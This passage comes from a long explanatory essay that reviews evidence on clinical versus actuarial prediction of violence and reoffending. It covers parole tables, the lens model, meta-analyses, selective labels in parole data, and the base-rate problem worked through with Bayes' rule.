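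Illinois began using such tables in 1933. Burgess (1936) explained in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that a "sociologist and actuary" gave the parole board a statement of each man's statistical chances before it considered his case. He added that the statistics almost always agreed with common sense. Married men with steady work and no record did well, and single men who drifted between jobs and broke prison rules did badly.

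Counting every fact equally produced scores similar to those from a weighted formula, although critics had immediately called equal counting absurd because some facts obviously matter more than others. When George Vold tried both methods on 1,192 cases from Minnesota, the weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.92, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Lloyd Ohlin later found that 12 of the items did as well as all 21.

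The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, a large American project on psychiatric patients, produced an instrument that uses a classification tree instead of adding points. In a classification tree, the answer to each question determines the next one. Monahan, Steadman and colleagues (2000) describe the instrument in *Developing a clinically useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk*. They followed 939 patients for 20 weeks after discharge, and 18.7% were violent. A computer searched 106 risk factors for the one most strongly related to violence, which was the seriousness of the patient's past arrests. It split the patients on that factor, then searched again within each group, so a question that mattered for patients with serious arrests might never come up for the others.

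The tree's designers also let it leave cases undecided. They called a group low-risk if its rate of violence was less than half the average, and high-risk if it was more than twice the average. They pooled the remaining patients and split them again. After three rounds, 27.4% of patients remained unclassified, and the researchers thought no available method could improve on the base rate in predicting their violence. In the low-risk groups, 22 of 478 patients had been violent, compared with 92 of 204 in the high-risk groups.

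The AUC was 0.80, but this was measured on the same patients whose data were used to build the tree. A search through 106 factors is bound to find some accidental patterns. The team later combined ten such trees and tested them on new patients. They expected 64% of the high-risk group and 1% of the low-risk group to be violent, but at first counted 35% and 9%. Under a slightly broader definition of violence, the observed rate in the high-risk group rose to 49%.

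The HCR-20, a form of structured professional judgment, also uses a list of facts but has no formula for combining them. The assessor rates ten historical factors from the person's past, five clinical factors about their present state of mind and five risk-management factors about their future circumstances. Each is rated as absent, possibly or partly present, or definitely present. In the current version, the assessor also judges how much each factor matters for this person and writes a formulation, which explains why the person has been violent and what might make them violent again. The assessor then decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high.

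The HCR-20 has no rule for turning its ratings into a final decision. A psychiatrist might rate Mark and conclude that his risk depends almost entirely on his drinking, and is low when he is sober and high otherwise. Allport would have recognized this as an attempt to understand Mark. But a colleague with identical ratings could reach a different conclusion. In *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, two trained raters chose the same final category for 35 of 50 patients and never disagreed by more than one category. They agreed well on most of the historical factors but poorly on the future ones, with agreement on one item barely above chance. Researchers still dispute whether the final judgment improves on simply adding up the ratings.

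### Why crude weights are enough

Vold's correlation of 0.92 was an early sign that exact weights matter little. Goldberg's study of psychosis and neurosis gave stronger evidence. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that formulas built from the clinicians' own weights beat 26 of the 29 clinicians in that study. The margin was small, with an average correlation with the correct diagnosis of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians.

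Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether formulas do well because they capture a clinician's expertise without the inconsistency. They built formulas with almost no expertise in them. For each fact, they chose only the direction of its weight, for instance that higher test scores point to better grades, and drew the size at random. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five tasks. They also tried weighting every fact equally, after putting all the facts on the same scale. The table gives the average correlation of each method's predictions with the truth. The last column is for weights that researchers fitted to one set of cases and tested on another.

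| Task | Judges | Formulas from judges' own weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
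| Values of ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In the four tasks about people, random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better. So the judges' weights reflected little expertise. The judges knew whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction, and a formula that used only that information could match or beat them as long as it was consistent.

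Equal weights even predicted better than fitted weights in three of the four tasks with figures for both. Fitted weights are the best possible for the cases that produced them, but with few cases they partly reflect luck. Dawes estimates that a researcher needs at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact before fitted weights do better. The study of grades had only nine per fact, with 90 students and ten facts. Goldberg had 861 patients and 11 test scores, which probably explains why fitted weights did so much better there. The VRAG's developers had about 50 men for each of their twelve items, though they had also used those men to choose the items.

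The other reason is that scores can agree closely even when they weight the same factors differently. Suppose one parole board counts past arrests twice as heavily as drinking, and another does the reverse. If arrests and drinking were uncorrelated, the two boards' scores would still have a correlation of 0.80. If arrests and drinking had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores would rise to 0.93. The two boards would release mostly the same men.

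The crudest example is Dawes's formula for how well a couple gets along, which is their rate of lovemaking minus their rate of fighting. He proposed it when a physician friend asked whether a formula could predict how well he and his wife got along. In data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only two of the 30 happy couples did.

None of these tasks involves violence. The closest evidence comes from parole, where Bernard Kirby fitted weights to the records of 455 federal prisoners and did slightly better than with arbitrary weights. Schuessler thought in 1955 that later research had weakened but not overturned Vold's conclusion, which still seems about right.

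Adding up points also works only if each fact shifts the risk in the same direction, whatever the other facts are. If living with a partner made most men less dangerous but jealous men more dangerous, a formula that always subtracted two points for it would underestimate the risk from jealous men. A classification tree can capture such a reversal, but it needs many cases to distinguish a real reversal from chance.

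### What people contribute

People still have to decide which facts, such as drinking and broken probation, are worth recording. Dawes thought that people, especially experts, were much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. His best illustration is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, rated a number of features, and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that used their ratings of the separate features did predict survival, which suggests that the doctors had identified useful information but combined it poorly.

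Even good formulas predict people rather poorly. A dean told Dawes that the difference between a formula's correlation of 0.4 and an admissions committee's 0.2 didn't matter, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the rest could be predicted, when much of a career depends on chance. Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan checked 22 early parole tables and found that they reduced errors by an average of only 16%, compared with making the same prediction for everyone. Most prisoners had middling scores, and for them the tables added little information beyond the overall rate.

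### The lens-model equation

Goldberg's result leaves open whether clinicians know anything that their formulas miss. Psychologists in the 1960s worked out an equation that separates the possibilities. It assumes that a judge sees a person through a set of recorded facts, or cues, as if through a lens:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's predictions and what happened. The other terms are also correlations, defined using two formulas. Both formulas are weighted sums of the same cues, one weighted to best predict the outcome and the other to best predict what the judge will say.

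- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the formula for the outcome. It measures how predictable people are from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the formula for the judge. It is high if the judge applies much the same weights every time.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas. It measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave over. It is positive if the judge tends to depart upward from their own formula for people who turn out more violent than the cues suggested.

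The equation follows from splitting both the outcome and the judgment into a part that the cues explain and a remainder. Neither remainder correlates with any weighted sum of the cues, so neither correlates with the explained parts. The first term comes from the correlation between the two explained parts, and the second from the correlation between the two remainders. The square roots measure the size of the remainders.

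A hypothetical psychiatrist rates many patients for violence. Re is 0.4, since violence is hard to predict, G is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7. If C is zero, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.22. A formula that imitates her has the same weights but applies them consistently, so Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.32. The gain comes from removing noise, as it did for Goldberg's formulas. The best formula would reach 0.40.

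Replacing the psychiatrist with the formula also discards everything in C. In this example the two square roots multiply to about 0.65, so a C of 0.1 would raise her accuracy to 0.29. She would match her own formula at a C of about 0.15, and the best formula at 0.27. These correlations are not large, but because the cues explain so little about violence, even modest insight into the rest would improve her predictions a lot.

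This makes part of Allport's claim testable. If clinicians often know people like John Brown well enough to tell that they will succeed despite a bad record, then clinicians should tend to be right when they depart from the formula, and C should be positive.

Researchers usually find that C is small, and often close to zero. As a rough check, Dawes's averages for Goldberg's task imply a C between zero and 0.10 if the clinicians' Rs was between 0.7 and 0.9. The same calculation for the three student tasks gives at most about 0.13.

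These low values are weaker evidence against Allport than they may seem, because Goldberg's clinicians never met the patients. They had the same 11 scores as the formula, so they could have raised C only by spotting useful patterns among the scores, and apparently they spotted few. A psychiatrist who has talked to Mark for two hours has information that no formula has received. To measure her C, researchers would need her written prediction, the coded facts and the outcome for each of many patients.

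She could have a positive C without understanding anyone, if she were reacting to a fact that nobody had coded, such as a patient's size. Adding that fact to the list would improve the formula and shrink her C, as would adding any real insight that she could express as a rating.

In the 1930s Ferris Laune tried to use personal knowledge in this way. He thought that people who knew a prisoner intimately could add to the official record, so he asked several inmates at an Illinois prison for their hunches about 150 men they lived among. By 1950 Ohlin and Richard Lawrence could compare the hunches about 110 of these men with what the men had done on parole. Schuessler reports that the hunches predicted slightly less well than Burgess's points, and that neither predicted much better than the overall rate. But hunches that predict less well than a formula on their own can still have a positive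 C. A fairer test would have added the hunch to Burgess's list as a twenty-second item, to see whether the predictions improved.

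## What happens when clinicians and formulas judge the same people

To compare clinicians fairly with a formula, researchers need to get predictions from both about the same people and then find out what those people did. The clinicians should have at least the facts that go into the formula. The formula should have been developed on data from a different group of people.

In Burgess's 1928 parole study, Burgess counted the favorable facts about each man, while three prison psychiatrists gave their own opinions of how the men would do. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists were also undecided about many of the men, whereas the count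 gave a prediction for all of them.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin asked counselors to predict the grades of new college students, and compared their predictions with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both of these, plus other test scores, an eight-page form about things like hobbies and the books in the student's home, and an interview with each student. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse than the formula for men.

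The most lopsided of the early results came from a psychiatric hospital. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman made a 30-item scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would benefit from electroshock. Some of the items were highly speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character, and Wittman weighted the items by judgment, based on earlier studies. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began. The table shows how often the scale and the psychiatrists were right.

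| Result of treatment | Psychiatrists right | Scale right | Scale's lead, in percentage points | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 36 | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 12 | 31 |
| Moderate improvement | 36% | 75% | 39 | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 45 | 66 |
| Full remission | 52% | 90% | 38 | 56 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The hospital's staff also judged the outcomes, so if they remembered their own predictions, the psychiatrists' figure is probably too high.

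When Meehl reviewed the field in a 1954 book, he found about 20 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. He judged that clinicians did better in only one, and a critic soon showed that its statistics were inflated and the result was a tie. Few of the 20 studies concerned violence. The book upset many clinicians, and researchers ran many more comparisons over the next decades.

### Half wins, half ties

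The largest general review is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s in which both people and a mechanical rule had predicted something about health or human behavior. They found 136, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis and parole violations to corporate bankruptcy. They left out studies that let clinicians skip hard cases while the formula had to predict for everyone.

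They also counted one method as better only if its lead was big enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% of the time and 60% of the time. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Clinicians did at least as well as the formula in more than half of the studies, so the result is less dramatic than people often suggest. Grove and Meehl thought ties should count in the formula's favor, since a formula usually costs less. That argument is good when the formula adds up test scores the hospital already has, but weaker for an instrument like the revised VRAG, which needs a trained assessor and an interview.

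But in most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less. If an interview or a fuller file gave clinicians the sort of insight Allport described, they should have clearly beaten the formula in many studies, but they did so in only eight. Those eight had no obvious feature in common, so they do not point to a kind of case in which clinicians excel. The clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they compared with the formula. Viljoen and colleagues add in their 2021 review that clinicians in Grove's studies compared especially badly when they had only an interview to go on.

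Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies in 2006 and came to a similar conclusion. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* puts the statistical advantage at 13% overall and 17% for violent or criminal behavior. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and urged both sides to be more moderate. They also found that the gap narrowed when clinicians knew the base rate. This makes sense if neglecting base rates is one of clinicians' main faults, and it suggests that telling them the base rate is an easy way to help.

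The 17% figure deserves some caution because Grove's review and Ægisdóttir's each included ten or fewer studies of offending, and those studies used formulas built for research, not the instruments that courts and hospitals use. Hundreds of papers on risk assessment have still cited the two reviews.

Formulas do not outperform clinicians in every field. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a review of 41 medical studies, reports that clinicians ranked patients by prognosis about as well as statistical models did, and sometimes better. The evidence is poor, since 39 of the studies had a high risk of bias, but the result might still be right. A doctor who expects a patient to die within the month soon learns whether the prediction was correct, and parole boards have fewer chances to learn this way.

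### The evidence on violence

In 1996, William Gardner, Charles Lidz and their colleagues published one of the better early comparisons for violence, *Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses*. Lidz and Gardner had already shown that emergency-room clinicians could pick out violent patients somewhat better than chance. For the new study, the researchers again used patients from a psychiatric emergency room, followed them in the community for six months, and compared the clinicians' ratings of concern with an actuarial prediction.

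The actuarial method flagged fewer patients who stayed peaceful and also missed fewer who became violent. Moving the cutoff cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, so the method must have been sorting the patients better. The main weakness is that the researchers estimated the formula's accuracy afterwards, from people whose outcomes they already knew. They corrected for the overestimate this produces, but a test on new patients would be stronger evidence.

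Many later writers treated the question as settled. By 2010, researchers had developed more than 400 risk assessment tools, and studies of unstructured judgment had almost stopped. In 2021, Viljoen and colleagues examined the evidence for this consensus. They found nine reviews that compared structured and unstructured judgments of offending. They then traced the 46 original studies of clinicians behind those reviews, which included 11,174 people in total. All six reviews that drew a conclusion favored the structured methods.

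The studies themselves were much weaker. Only 12 of the 46 compared clinicians with a risk assessment tool on the same people. Another 25 included no structured method, so the reviewers compared their clinicians with tools tested elsewhere. Researchers recorded the clinicians' own judgments of risk in only 15 of the 46 studies. In 19 they inferred those judgments from a legal decision, the practice Litwack had criticized, and in 12 they used some other stand-in, such as whether a patient had finished treatment.

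The conditions were also unequal. Most of the clinicians were doing their ordinary jobs and may have prevented some of the violence they predicted. The structured ratings always came from researchers, who were not in a position to prevent violence and probably had more time to complete them.

Another problem is that nine of the ten studies comparing clinicians with a research formula used one that nobody had tested on new people. This can greatly inflate a formula's measured accuracy. In Mossman's 1994 analysis, formulas had an average AUC of 0.89 on the people used to build them and 0.71 on others. His later averages for clinicians, between 0.67 and 0.72, are very close to the second figure. The people and the kinds of violence differed, so these figures don't prove that clinicians and formulas are equally accurate. But a good part of the formulas' apparent lead in the older literature could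 come from testing them on the people used to build them.

Viljoen and colleagues expected tools to be better than clinicians, but concluded only that the existing evidence was too weak to establish it. Jodi Viljoen had no obvious motive to be hard on the evidence for tools, since she helped write a risk assessment tool for adolescents, which the reviewed studies did not include.

The team then did the review they thought was missing. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that directly compared a tool's total score with unstructured judgment. The team registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose methods that would give a result they liked. They found 31 studies, with 169 estimates and 45,673 judgments of risk.

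The tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than clinicians did. This result held after the researchers accounted for each study's risk of bias, and it held across different populations, settings and outcome measures. This is the best evidence on the question, and it makes it very hard to defend the general claim that clinicians predict violence as well as tools do.

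### Starr's objection

In 2014 the legal scholar Sonja Starr complained that people treated the superiority of risk tools as "gospel". She saw "no persuasive evidence" that the tools predicted reoffending better than judges. As Viljoen and colleagues quote her, she acknowledged that dozens of studies favored formulas, but objected that some did not, that the formulas' average advantage was not drastic, and that most of the studies were about other subjects, such as medical diagnosis and business failure.

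The last objection was strong in 2014 but is much weaker now, because all the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis concerned offending. Starr's point that formulas do not always do better remains true of individual studies. But their advantage held across populations and settings, so a court would need a specific reason to think it was an exception.

Her point about the size of the difference has held up better. With 45,673 judgments, even a small difference may be statistically significant. The American Psychological Association, which supports the tools, told the Supreme Court in the *Coble* case only that structured methods could offer "a modest advantage over unstructured approaches". A modest advantage could mean many fewer assaults or needless detentions in a state that decides thousands of cases a year, but it is much less reassuring to one defendant who wants to know whether his score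 is right.

*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* notes that false alarms discredited clinicians in the 1970s and 1980s, and argues that saying only that modern instruments predict better is too optimistic. If violence is rare enough, a tool can predict it better than a clinician and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Designers who test their own tools

Many of the researchers who test risk tools invented them or sell the manuals and training. According to Palo Alto University, a 2013 meta-analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel found that studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive accuracy of independent studies. Twenty-five of the studies had an author who had designed or translated the tool, and none disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

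The gap could arise without dishonesty, because designers know their instrument well and may train their raters more carefully. In that case, their results show how the tool performs when it is used well. Designers may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Either way, a hospital that buys the tool should expect results closer to the independent figure. The size of the gap depends on the cutoff, and when the researchers counted people at moderate risk as low-risk, they found no clear gap.

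Ryland et al. (2025) reviewed the tools that police use, combining 29 studies of more than 256,000 people in nine countries, and again found better results where a tool's developers had led the research. The average AUC was 0.67 overall and 0.64 for tools that predict violence between partners. Those figures are no better than Mossman's averages for psychiatrists, though police officers work with different people and often with far less information.

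### Does the assessor's final judgment help?

If formulas combine information better than people do, an assessor's final rating on the HCR-20 or a similar instrument should predict less accurately than the sum of the item scores. Researchers can check this easily because the same form contains both.

Chevalier (2017) compared the assessors' final ratings with the sums in 69 samples totaling 10,871 people. The average AUC was 0.701 for the final ratings and 0.698 for the sums, and the difference was statistically significant in only eight samples. On average, the assessors' discretion made no measurable difference to accuracy, which is a better result than one would have predicted from the 136 studies.

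Perhaps the assessors' accuracy comes mostly from the list of items. An assessor who has just rated 20 relevant facts, one at a time, is unlikely to forget the years without violence or to fixate on one lurid threat. Most final ratings may also closely follow the sum of the item scores, in which case the two could hardly differ in accuracy. Even if the two are equally accurate on average, the assessors may still know something that the items don't cover. The rating and the sum could be wrong about different people, and then combining them would be more accurate than using either alone.

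Actuarial instruments and structured professional judgment also perform about equally well in most reviews that compare them. Singh, Grann and Fazel found this in 2011 in 68 studies with 25,980 people, according to Palo Alto University, and so did a 2012 analysis of 73 samples. They found that whether a tool suited the population and the kind of offense mattered more than which of the two approaches it used. But for sexual offending, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon concluded in 2009 that actuarial tools improved on unstructured judgment by more than structured professional judgment did, though few studies had compared the methods directly. Actuarial tools also did better in the police studies.

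On this evidence, a hospital can get a formulation and a treatment plan without losing much accuracy. Quinsey's 1998 demand that actuarial methods replace everything else looks too strong. Clinicians seem to predict badly mainly when they choose which information to consider.

### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018, a much-discussed experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid seemed to show that untrained people could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts and prisons use to score that risk. Dressel and Farid recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave the participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend. Viljoen and colleagues report that the participants' accuracy was similar to that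 of COMPAS.

The experiment may show that COMPAS was not worth buying, but it is less favorable to human judgment than it looks. Nobody met a defendant, so the experiment did not test whether understanding a person helps. The participants combined a few facts in their heads, as Goldberg's clinicians did with test scores.

The researchers also told participants immediately after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, which is help that no judge gets. By the twentieth case, an attentive participant would have a decent idea of how often the defendants reoffended and which facts to take seriously. Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs this kind of feedback.

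Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues tested the objection in 2020 and found that risk assessment tools significantly outperformed participants who received no feedback. The two experiments suggest that untrained people can learn to match a simple tool if they regularly get feedback on their predictions, but do worse than the tool without it. Judges and clinicians seldom get such feedback, so the no-feedback condition is closer to real practice. A court could in principle record its judges' predictions and report the results to them every year, but that feedback would not come within seconds of each prediction.

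Both experiments compared workers recruited online with tools from the late 2010s, which used modest amounts of data. A court cannot infer from either experiment how people compare with later systems.

### The people nobody released

All of these comparisons depend on knowing who went on to commit violence, but researchers can learn that only about people who had the chance. When a parole board keeps a man in prison, nobody learns whether he would have attacked someone outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because only the people someone chose to release have a recorded outcome, or "label".

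The problem can make a formula look better than it is. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records on paper. At the hearing, 50 of them calmly describe their plans for work, and the other 50 say they mean to take revenge on someone. The board releases the first 50, and five of them commit a violent crime. A formula that learns from the released men will give everyone with that record a 10% risk, including the 50 who talked of revenge. A researcher might then conclude that the board locked up 50 low-risk men needlessly, when it had acted on statements that were not in their files.

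In their 2018 work on bail, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Laqueur and Copus (2022) explain the method, called contraction, in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*. Suppose a strict judge releases 50 of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 80, and both see similar defendants. Researchers build a formula from the strict judge's cases and test it on the lenient judge's. The strict judge would have jailed about 30 of the 80 people the lenient judge released, so their outcomes show how the formula does on people researchers could not otherwise have checked.

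The method is limited by the release rate of the most lenient judge. If the most lenient member of a parole board releases 40% of prisoners, the method can't show how the other 60% would have behaved if released. Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus faced this problem in New York, where the parole board released only about 20% of the men who came before it between 2012 and 2015. They also had no record of which board members had heard which case, so they looked for other ways to check.

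Laqueur and Copus built their formula by machine learning, in which a computer searches for the combination of facts that predicts best. They trained it on the 4,168 men released on parole, using 91 facts about each man, such as his age, past arrests and sentence. On men it had not been trained on, its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest within three years and a little over 0.7 for arrest for a violent felony. They then ran three checks on the men whom the board had refused.

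- **Second hearings.** If the board had seen damning things that the data lacked, it should have gone on refusing these men more often than their records would suggest. The researchers had 3,642 men who came back for a second hearing. From the records, they expected the board to release 20% of them, and it released 24%. The men may have improved in the meantime, since two years usually passed between hearings.
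- **Men who served their full sentence.** The board refused 6,784 men who later left prison anyway because their sentence ran out. The formula predicted that 9% of them would face arrest for a violent felony within three years. The true figure was 11.7%, so these men were about 30% more dangerous than they looked on paper.
- **A more generous year.** In 2017, after bad press and a change of members, the board released 31% of applicants. The formula predicted violent arrests correctly over the following year, at 3%, but it expected 15% of the men to be arrested for something and the police arrested 17.6%. If the extra men caused the whole error, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted.

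So the board had a little information that the formula lacked, or at least the men it refused were somewhat worse risks than their records suggested. In the lens model, this is a small sign of a positive C. Laqueur and Copus calculated what the board could have achieved by releasing the men with the lowest predicted risk, first assuming that the formula was right about the men in prison. They then made a generous allowance for the board's information by assuming that these men's true risk was twice as high.

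| New York, 2015 | What the board did | By predicted risk | By predicted risk, if refused men are twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested within three years, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Arrested for a violent felony, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Share of men released, with no more arrests | 20% | 80% | 49% |

Even on the harsher assumption, the board could have released more than twice as many men without raising either arrest rate, or could have halved the rate of violent arrests among those it released. The researchers also estimate that it could have removed the racial differences in release rates while keeping almost all of these gains.

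These effects are much larger than the 10% or 17% in the general reviews, probably because the board and the formula had different aims. The board may lawfully consider what a man deserves as well as what he will do. Men who had committed second-degree murder rarely offended again, and only about 1% of those released were arrested for violence, compared with almost 12% of men who had committed third-degree burglary. Yet a board member is much more likely to end up in the newspapers for releasing a murderer than for releasing a burglar. The board also had the men's COMPAS scores. When the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organization, read the transcripts of 168 hearings that ended in refusal, it found that most of the men had low scores.

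Laqueur and Copus say they cannot tell whether the board judged risk badly or cared more about other things. The study is therefore poor evidence about how well people can predict violence when they try, but good evidence about how well an institution protects the public when it relies on discretion. The researchers predict that if the board had released every man who applied between 2012 and 2015, 8% would have been arrested for a violent felony within three years. Among the men the board chose to release, the figure was 6.9%.

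## Rare violence and false alarms

Serious violence is fairly rare even among men applying for parole, which makes it hard to predict. Even a method that seldom misclassifies a harmless man as dangerous will produce many false alarms, because so many of the men are harmless.

Paul Meehl took up this problem the year after his book on clinical and statistical prediction. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. If 95% of patients are harmless, a test has to be right more than 95% of the time to improve on calling everyone harmless. Meehl and Rosen complained that psychologists almost never reported base rates, which made it difficult or impossible to tell whether most tests met this standard.

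The VRAG can fail this standard even when it ranks people well. In *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves*, Szmukler, Everitt and Leese (2011) reanalyzed a study of 364 mentally disordered offenders discharged from hospital. Within two years, courts convicted 26 of them (7.1%) of a violent offense. The VRAG's AUC was 0.77, which is high for such an instrument. If the hospitals had flagged everyone in bin 7 or above, they would have flagged 60 patients, including 12 of the 26, and been right about 302 of the 364. They would have been right about 338 if they had flagged nobody, and no cutoff would have done better.

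But this standard counts all mistakes as equally bad. A hospital might accept flagging 48 harmless patients to catch 12 violent ones if a flag meant only an extra appointment. To decide what a flag should lead to, the hospital needs to know how likely a flagged patient is to become violent.

### Bayes' rule

That probability is the positive predictive value. Bayes' rule calculates it from the sensitivity (S), the specificity (P) and the base rate (b):

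positive predictive value = S × b ÷ [S × b + (1 − P) × (1 − b)]

Here S × b is the share of all patients who are violent and flagged, and (1 − P) × (1 − b) is the share who are harmless but flagged. The table applies the rule to a million people at several approximate base rates. It assumes a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, about what a good instrument for predicting violence can achieve.

| Base rate | Example | Violent people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Positive predictive value |
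|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Offending within about four years, in studies of risk tools | 168,000 | 228,000 | 42% |
| 6% | Any violence within six months, patients of an inner-city service | 42,000 | 282,000 | 13% |
| 1% | Serious violence within a year, patients with psychosis | 7,000 | 297,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | Homicide within a year, patients with psychosis | 70 | 299,970 | 0.02% |

In every row, the method catches 70% of the violent people and clears 70% of the others, but in the last row it flags nearly 4,300 harmless people for each killer it catches. A company that screens chatbot users for future killers could easily face an even lower base rate. Even with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, 11 of every 12 flags would be wrong at a base rate of 1%.

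People often miss this because they confuse two probabilities that sound alike. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake a sign's sensitivity for its predictive value. Even if 70% of patients who kill someone had threatened to do so, fewer than 1% of patients who make threats might go on to kill someone.

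### What a flag has meant in practice

In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), Fazel, Singh and colleagues combined results for nine widely used tools, including the VRAG and the HCR-20. The 73 samples included almost 25,000 people, about 24% of whom offended. In the typical sample, 41% of people the violence tools rated moderate or high risk became violent, and 91% of those rated low risk did not.

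The 41% is close to the 42% in the table partly by coincidence. The 24% base rate includes samples in which researchers were predicting sexual or general offending. In the samples for violence, the median base rate was 32%, and the tools had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of only 36%. By Bayes' rule, those figures give a predictive value of about 40% and imply that the tools flagged almost three-quarters of the people assessed.

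The tools did better at identifying people who were safe to release. The chance of violence was about 32% overall and 9% among people rated low risk. Fazel and colleagues calculated that hospital staff could discharge ten low-rated patients for each one who became violent, and would have to detain two flagged patients to prevent one from being violent. They concluded that the tools could help to screen out low-risk people but should not decide detention on their own. But both figures depend on the base rate. If 1% of patients committed serious violence, staff using the method in the table would have to detain 43 flagged patients to prevent one from doing so. A 99% success rate among released patients would not show that the method worked, because staff would get the same rate by releasing everyone.

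A label like "high risk" therefore means different things in different places. Researchers compared 57 samples, with about 13,000 people, in which some people were rated high-risk. The median rate of violence in the high-risk groups was 12.9% a year, but the rate was below 6.5% in a quarter of the samples and above 19% in another quarter. For the VRAG alone, the rates ranged from 6.5% to 75%. The extremes are less reliable because the researchers converted every result to a yearly rate, including those from short studies.

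Much of this variation followed the base rate. For each extra percentage point of violence among people with lower ratings, the high-risk group had 7% higher odds of violence (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). With ten extra points, the odds were nearly twice as high. A judge who doesn't know the local base rate therefore learns little about a defendant's probability of violence from a "high risk" rating.

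### Too few cases to learn from

Rare violence also makes it hard to build a formula. In the study of 364 patients, 12 of the 60 people in the top three bins (20%) became violent, but Szmukler and colleagues calculated that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The problem is far worse for homicide, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, researchers would have to follow 260,000 patients for a year to observe 26 killings.

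More data would solve this problem but would not stop the false alarms. Even if researchers knew a method's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the method would still flag thousands of harmless people for each killer.

Clinicians have even fewer cases to learn from. A psychiatrist who looks after 200 patients with psychosis a year for 30 years should expect less than one homicide by those patients.

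Understanding does have one advantage here, because someone who grasps what a person is trying to do can recognize preparations for an attack without having seen a similar one. A nurse who finds a patient's loaded gun, a map of his ex-wife's route to work and a farewell letter has reason to be alarmed even without data on past cases. Whether she should consider an attack probable depends on how strong this evidence is compared with the base rate of attacks.

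### How strong the evidence must be

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is how common the evidence is among people who become violent, divided by how common it is among people who don't. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A flag from the method in the table has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3. Mark's VRAG score is weaker evidence. In Ontario, where the base rate was 31%, his bin had a 44% rate of violence, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.75. With Zurich's base rate of 18%, the same ratio would give him a 28% risk. The Zurich researchers observed a rate of 19%, so adjusting for the base rate removes about two-thirds of the error.

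The next table shows how large a likelihood ratio someone needs to reach a given probability of violence.

| Base rate | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | already above | 3.2 | 28.5 |
| 6% | 1.7 | 16 | 141 |
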